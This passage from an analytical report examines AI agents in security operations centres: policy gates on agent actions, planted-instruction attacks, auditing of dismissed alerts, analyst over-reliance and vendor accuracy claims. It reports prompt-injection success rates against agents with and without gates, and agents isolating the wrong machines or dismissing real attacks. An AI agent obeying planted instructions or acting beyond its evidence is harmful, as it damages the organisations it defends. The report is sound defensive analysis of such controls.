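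A separate result makes this more plausible. Eight of the 10 planted instructions succeeded with the trust check off, and none did with it on. Eight failures would be 53% of the 15 cases in that group, so it would be odd for an agent with no gate to fail on only 22%. Agent-Lock may therefore have prevented more harm than the table shows, but confirming this would require the original counts.

A larger set of incidents would help, and so would testing the rules. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a general gate for computer commands that gave the right verdict on all 61 cases in a fixed set. Jing then introduced 50 defects into the gate, one at a time, and a wider collection of tests detected 46 of them. Three of the four undetected defects exposed gaps in the test cases, including one that involved `su`, a command for switching to another user's account. A SOC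 could do the same by deleting the domain controller rule and checking that at least one test then fails.

### Policy text in a prompt is not a gate

A team could instead write its rules into the agent's prompt, but the effect is unpredictable. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) asked two models for response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. The models chose from five actions: collecting forensic evidence, isolating a host, resetting administrator passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a host. Isolating or restoring a host required approval.

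| Model | Plans that broke a rule, no policy in prompt | Plans that broke a rule, policy in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Adding the policy more than doubled Claude's rate of rule-breaking plans and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. Barbieri and colleagues don't identify a cause. They repeated the whole test three times and the results hardly changed, so the increase for Claude probably wasn't due to chance.

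A rule engine then checked the 800 plans and removed 466 actions that lacked approval (431 restorations and 35 isolations). Barbieri and colleagues report that it removed no step that the analysts had taken in the same incident. This offers limited reassurance, because the models proposed exactly 431 restorations and 35 isolations that the analysts hadn't carried out, so none of the removals could count as a loss under this measure.

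The analysts' plans broke no rules, but this comparison favours them. The researchers had no approval logs, so they inferred approval for the analysts' isolations from the recorded tasks. Some of the models' isolations might also have been approved if anyone had asked. The engine can also defer an action to a person instead of removing it, which seems better when approval records are incomplete.

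The engine didn't correct the most common omission, which was password resets. Across the 800 plans, the models left out 515 resets that analysts had carried out, and no rule required them. The engine can insert a missing step, but its only rule for a missing containment step applied to a particular kind of remote-control attack that didn't occur in the 200 incidents.

#### What blocking costs

Stricter gates slow the response. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* tested a gate in 2,250 simulated runs across five incidents and several configurations. The full gate reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 64% to zero, but containing the incident took 4.7 steps instead of 2.4. Checking only the policy and the format of requests still let 4% through. The gate could also turn a command into a trial run that changes nothing, which would let an agent keep working without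 doing damage. A scripted program stood in for the language model, so the test isolates the effect of the gate but doesn't show how a real agent would respond to a refusal.

Gates also block some legitimate actions. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that a general gate cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly denied 11.1% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a SOC that needed 100 legitimate containment actions would have to carry out about 11 of them another way while the attacks continued.

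### Permitted actions that are still wrong

The most obvious gap in these rules is a permitted action against the wrong machine. GPT-5.2 often made this mistake in the OpenSec simulations described earlier, and Barnes found it in the other three models too. DeepSeek 3.2 took at least one wrong containment action in 65% of incidents, Gemini 3 in 57.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 45%. All four models took about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. If the wrong target is an ordinary laptop and the action exceeds no quota, a gate like Agent-Lock is unlikely to stop the request.

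A gate might help if it checked the trace and blocked the agent from isolating a host until the agent had retrieved trusted evidence about it. Only 37.5–54.2% of the models' containment actions came after they had retrieved such evidence about the target, so this gate would have stopped roughly half of them. Barnes doesn't report how many of that half were correct, so the harm from blocking them is unknown.

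A gate can also permit the wrong kind of action. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) let a 14-billion-parameter model request only a few actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Ordinary code checked the details of each request and wrote the command. The researchers fed 54 staged alerts into a live system, which produced 41 requests.

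| Staged attack | Requests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 | All correctly asked to block the attacker's address |
| Remote control of a machine | 1 | Asked to kill a process but took the target from the wrong log field |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 | All asked to block an address when the right response was to disable the user |

The gate's rules would reject the second kind of request because its target wasn't in the right format. The last four were valid requests to block a real attacker's address, so the rules would allow them. The intruder could then log in again from another address with the same account. Koutidis and colleagues count this as a success because the model stayed within the list of permitted actions. But the only remaining safeguard was manual approval, which every request needed, and the system executed none of the 41 requests.

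The gate also couldn't help when the agent made no request, because it only filters requests. This happened with 13 of the 14 alerts about remote control.

A gate can also allow an unjustified action when the cited evidence is real. Suppose an agent asks to isolate a laptop, claiming that it is contacting an attacker's server, and cites a real record from a trusted monitoring tool, but the record shows the laptop downloading a software update. Agent-Lock's rules would allow the isolation because the record exists, its source has a high trust score and the laptop isn't critical. Preventing this requires checking whether the record supports the claim before the request reaches the gate.

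### Closing an alert as a gated action

Agent-Lock's listed actions include isolating hosts, blocking addresses and revoking access, but not closing alerts. If an agent wrongly decided that an attack was harmless, it would not request any of the listed actions, so the gate would have nothing to check.

A team can change this by making the agent submit a request to close each alert. AIDA, the multi-agent triage system described earlier, already demands more evidence for a dismissal, but a language model decides whether the evidence is sufficient. A gate could enforce the parts of that standard that ordinary code can test:

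- The required searches ran without errors and covered the right machine and period.
- The request cites a record that supports a benign explanation, from a field that outsiders can't write to.
- The alert doesn't concern a Tier 0 machine, since a person should review those.

If a request fails any of these conditions, the gate keeps the alert open and either prompts the agent for more evidence or escalates the alert.

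The second condition addresses the alerts that Tsegai and colleagues found were dismissed after empty searches. Escalating all of them would send analysts about 230 more alerts, including about 42 missed attacks, so a team might apply the rule only to its more important machines. If those machines accounted for 10% of alerts and the errors were evenly spread, analysts would get about 23 more alerts, including about four of the missed attacks, and the alerts for the rest would stay closed.

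Limits on how many alerts an agent can close are harder to set. A limit for each detection rule would have stopped an agent from dismissing all the web-scanning alerts in the benchmark, but it would also have sent analysts most of the benign alerts about mail logins.

The gate can catch more errors if its rules compare the records an agent cites. In the earlier file-server example, the agent misread a UTC timestamp and dismissed the alert as planned maintenance. The maintenance record was real, so a rule that only required a benign explanation with a valid citation would have let the agent close the alert. A rule that compared the alert and maintenance times in UTC would have found that they didn't match and kept the alert open.

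## Human review and the error rates vendors report

When an action gate keeps an alert open, a person decides what to do with it. That person sees the agent's requests and escalations, but not the attacks the agent dismissed. To find those, a team has to reopen closed alerts. If one dismissal in 1,000 hides an attack, the team must reopen about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The figures published by Sophos, Exaforce and Dropzone AI, which all sell AI for security operations, don't include a rate of missed attacks.

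### Approvals, escalations and dismissals

A person can approve each action before it takes effect. Aaron Bugal, a security executive at Sophos, told PCQuest that some decisions need this approval, while software can make others if a person supervises and can interrupt. Supervision works best for actions that are easy to undo. Bugal gives the example of stopping a user from opening new sessions while a senior analyst investigates.

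Whether a reviewer approves a request depends on what the reviewer checks. Koutidis and colleagues' tests included requests to block an intruder's address instead of disabling the stolen account. A reviewer who checked only that the address was malicious would have approved them.

A person can also review every alert the agent escalates. A careful reviewer of the 230 ALERT-BENCH alerts that AIDA escalated would have found all 12 false alarms but none of the seven missed attacks, because AIDA had not escalated them. If AIDA had dismissed 50 more attacks, the share of escalations that were attacks would have fallen only from 95% to 93%, and the reviewer could not have told from the shorter queue that the agent had become much worse.

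The third option is to audit dismissals by reinvestigating a random sample of closed alerts. The auditor should start from the alert and the raw logs, not from the agent's summary.

### How many dismissals to audit

If a share r of dismissals are missed attacks, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The table uses a rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Dismissals audited | Chance of including a missed attack |
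|---|---|
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,995 | 95% |

A sample of 1,000 dismissals contains one missed attack on average, but more than a third of such samples contain none. The table also assumes that the auditor recognises every missed attack. An auditor who recognises 80% of them would need to review 3,744 dismissals for a 95% chance of finding one.

At ten minutes each, 2,995 audits take about 500 hours. Bugal recommends reviewing completed investigations, especially in the first 90 to 180 days. A team that audited 20 dismissals a day would have an 83% chance of finding a missed attack after 90 days and a 97% chance after 180. If the team changed the model or its instructions, it would have to start the count again, because the earlier audits covered a different agent.

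Finding no errors in 2,995 audits suggests that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, but it may still be above zero. An agent that dismisses 8,000 alerts a day could therefore miss up to eight attack alerts among them.

A team can find errors faster by auditing more of the dismissals that are likely to be wrong. Across the five approaches that Tsegai and colleagues first tested, 18% of dismissals were missed attacks when no search had returned a record, compared with 9% when at least one had. The group with at least one record still contained most of the missed attacks, so the team should sample both groups and weight each group's results by its size.

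### What practitioners trust and fear

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who worked in SOCs at 17 organisations. They were nine security engineers, seven analysts, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and averaged 79 minutes.

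Each participant listed possible uses for a model, ranked them by impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. The interviewer also asked them to rate five risks: hallucination, bias, declining performance, over-reliance and data leakage.

Participants trusted models most with language tasks, such as writing incident reports and summarising news about threats. A majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis, partly because a general-purpose model lacks information about what is normal in a particular organisation. One manager's model kept flagging backups as data theft because both involve large encrypted transfers at night. Some SOCs did use models for more than language tasks. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had deployed one to triage alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places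 within an impossibly short time.

In almost all the interviews, participants rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above hallucination, because they expected it to cause missed attacks. One manager described how analysts could skip a review because the model has been right so far, then skip more, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to leave to it. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. Participants blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine contributes to the decision.

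Most participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final decision to a person. That would reduce missed attacks at first, but it would add to the workload and fatigue that participants blamed for skipped reviews. Some thought only experts could reliably spot a model's errors, although others saw models as most useful to junior staff.

The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure how often analysts rely on a wrong answer. The interviewer introduced over-reliance as one of the five risks, which may have made it more prominent, though participants had raised concerns freely beforehand. Most participants came from Western Europe, and the models they used probably changed during the 16 months of interviews.

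Usage records from one SOC fit what the participants described. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months and found that the analysts used models mainly to make sense of evidence and gather context, not to make high-stakes decisions. But a model's explanation can determine the analyst's verdict. If a model wrongly describes an intruder's command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert without asking the model for a decision.

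### Whether analysts catch a model's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated advice too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that this bias produces: people follow wrong advice, or they overlook a problem that the tool didn't flag. A SOC analyst makes the first error by agreeing to isolate a healthy server, and the second by leaving an alert closed after the tool wrongly dismissed it.

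According to the same summary, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the log record that supports a claim is therefore probably more useful than another paragraph of reasoning. One engineer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues warned that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer.

The largest experiment on AI assistance for SOC analysts provides little evidence on this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, produced it with Dropzone AI. The researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two simulated alerts each, using either Dropzone's agent or conventional tools (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, 2025).

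| | With Dropzone | Conventional tools | Time saved with Dropzone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to cloud storage | 97% accurate | 86% accurate | 45% |
| Failed logins | 85% accurate | 81% accurate | 61% |

If the groups were equal in size and these percentages are the shares of participants who were right, the four-point difference on the second alert could easily be due to chance. The alliance's release, *New CSA Study Finds AI Improves Analyst Accuracy, Speed and Consistency* (2025), claims that assisted analysts were 22–29% more accurate. The percentages in the table give relative gains of 13% and 5%, so the release either uses a different measure or contains a mistake.

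Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, which Virtualization Review presents as a sign that the assisted analysts didn't over-rely on the tool. The similar ratings are weak evidence of this, because an analyst who accepts a wrong answer can be just as confident as one who works out the right answer. Testing over-reliance requires cases where the tool is wrong, and Virtualization Review's account mentions none.

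Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports on a study outside the SOC in which people with a language model were better at routine tasks such as spotting phishing emails. On harder tasks, such as choosing defences against complex threats, they sometimes followed the model's incorrect suggestions and gave less reliable answers. The cases a SOC sends to a person are often the harder ones.

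None of this measures what share of an agent's wrong verdicts trained analysts catch. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment that could measure it. Junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model, and the researchers would vary the reasoning, citations and confidence the model shows. The experiment would need to include some alerts that the model confidently but wrongly dismisses.

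A team can reduce the risk in the meantime by having reviewers record a verdict before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But this takes about as long as investigating without the agent, so it is better suited to audits and the most serious actions than to every escalation. The team could also add replayed attacks paired with wrong dismissals to the audit and count how many the auditors catch.

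#### Summaries written with and without a person

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues studied incident summaries using 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025). *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that researchers built while working as analysts in a SOC, summarises the results. Summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Summaries that people and the model wrote together took less effort and could be more readable and consistent.

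This supports having people help write the summary rather than just asking them to approve it. Someone writing from the incident records may notice that a compromised account is missing, which is hard to do with only a finished summary and nothing to compare it with.

### What 99% accuracy can mean

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts in a day, and 1% of them are attacks. The three systems below are all 99% accurate.

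| System | Missed attacks (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every alert | 100 | 0 |
| Makes equal numbers of both errors | 50 | 50 |
| Escalates every attack | 0 | 100 |

D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day* makes a similar point with the same daily volume. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and D3 sells a competing product. However, the article suggests a useful test for buyers, which is to disconnect a data source during a demonstration and see whether the product still gives a verdict.

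Accuracy can also be misleading when attacks are rare, because a system that dismisses every alert scores highly. In a 2026 report covered by Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached*, Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford of Aunoo AI cite a practitioner's test of a language model on 348 known false positives and one synthetic attack. The model was 71% accurate and missed the attack. Dismissing all 349 alerts would also have missed it, but with 99.7% accuracy. The test was informal and described on Reddit, and one attack is too few to establish a miss rate.

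### Three vendor figures

Sophos manages detection and response for more than 60,000 customers. Bugal told PCQuest that autonomous functions review, resolve and close more than half of that service's cases. Exaforce writes in Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* that its customer Invisible Technologies cut its average investigation time by 95%. Dropzone promotes the 148-participant experiment on its site, where *CSA Benchmark Study* calls it independent, but the alliance's release names Dropzone as a partner in the report.

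| Vendor and figure | What the figure is a share of | Who set the correct answer | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, more than 50% closed autonomously | Cases in its managed service | Nobody, since it counts closures and not correct ones | No rate given |
| Exaforce, 95% less time | One customer's previous average investigation time | Nobody, since it measures speed | No rate given |
| Dropzone, 97% and 85% accurate | Results from assisted participants on two simulated alerts | Presumably the study's designers | Not measured among dismissed alerts |

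Only Dropzone's figure measures accuracy, and it describes people working with the agent. The experiment used alerts that had already reached a person, so it couldn't show how many attacks an agent would dismiss on its own.

The other two figures would improve if an agent closed alerts carelessly. In Help Net Security's account of the Chuvakin and Rochford report, Merlin Gillespie, technology chief at the security firm Cybanetix, similarly argues that a product that shows people fewer alerts may have become better at recognising benign activity or may be hiding attacks. Sophos says it uses several systems to assess a case and sends some uncertain cases to senior analysts. Without an error rate for the closed cases, outsiders can't tell how well this works.

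### Products in production

Chuvakin and Rochford drew on more than 30 vendor briefings, public comments from practitioners, and interviews with security chiefs and engineers who run these products. They found that most deployments were narrow, with the AI adding context to alerts, summarising investigations or drafting reports while analysts kept the authority to decide. Many trials led only to a small deployment of this kind.

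There were exceptions, including a large European company that automated its phishing triage within weeks. The report isn't a random survey, and both authors have ties to the industry, since Google Cloud sells security software and Rochford co-founded an AI company. The account has no information about who paid for the research.

Adoption figures vary widely. The research firm Gartner put the market adoption of AI SOC agents at 1–5% in 2025. In its 2026 report, according to SC Media's *Guide helps organizations evaluate AI in security operations centers*, Gartner placed them at the "Peak of Inflated Expectations", but that label describes hype and not use. Surveys from vendors give much higher figures:

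- Prophet Security surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports that 40% ran AI in their SOC and 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Of the teams that had built their own tools, 46% had scrapped or replaced them.
- Dropzone's survey, covered in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, found that 39% used AI in full production. A quarter worried that incorrect AI investigations or actions would affect security.

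Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap. "AI in the SOC" can include a chatbot that explains commands, while Gartner counted agents. A Dropzone executive told ITPro that most AI in British and European SOCs still depends on people to direct it. *Chapter 3* of a survey by Darktrace, another vendor, warns that respondents may misidentify the kind of AI they use and that managers report higher adoption than average. People who answer such surveys may also be more interested in AI than those who don't.

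The same surveys suggest that agents don't have to be perfect to be useful. Dropzone's respondents said 55% of alerts were never investigated. A Ponemon Institute survey paid for by Crogl, another AI vendor, also found that most alerts go uninvestigated, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). If a team chose 45% of its alerts at random and investigated them perfectly, it would still miss 55% of attack alerts. Real teams start with the alerts that look most serious, so they should do better than that. Both sponsors also benefit from a large backlog, because they market their products as a solution to it.

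### No before-and-after measurement

No independent published study appears to have measured how many attacks a working SOC missed before and after it added a check on its agent.

One reason may be the time auditing takes. Suppose a new check halves the share of dismissals that are missed attacks, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. A team would need to audit about 23,500 dismissals before adding the check and the same number after to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes each, the audits would take nearly 8,000 hours.

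The test would take much less work with staged attacks, because the team would know which alerts to look for. If a check cut the share of staged attacks the agent dismissed from 20% to 10%, about 200 attacks before the change and 200 after it would give the same chance of detecting the improvement. They would have to be different attacks, not 200 alerts from one web scan. Someone other than the vendor should choose the attacks and hide the answers from the people who tune the agent.
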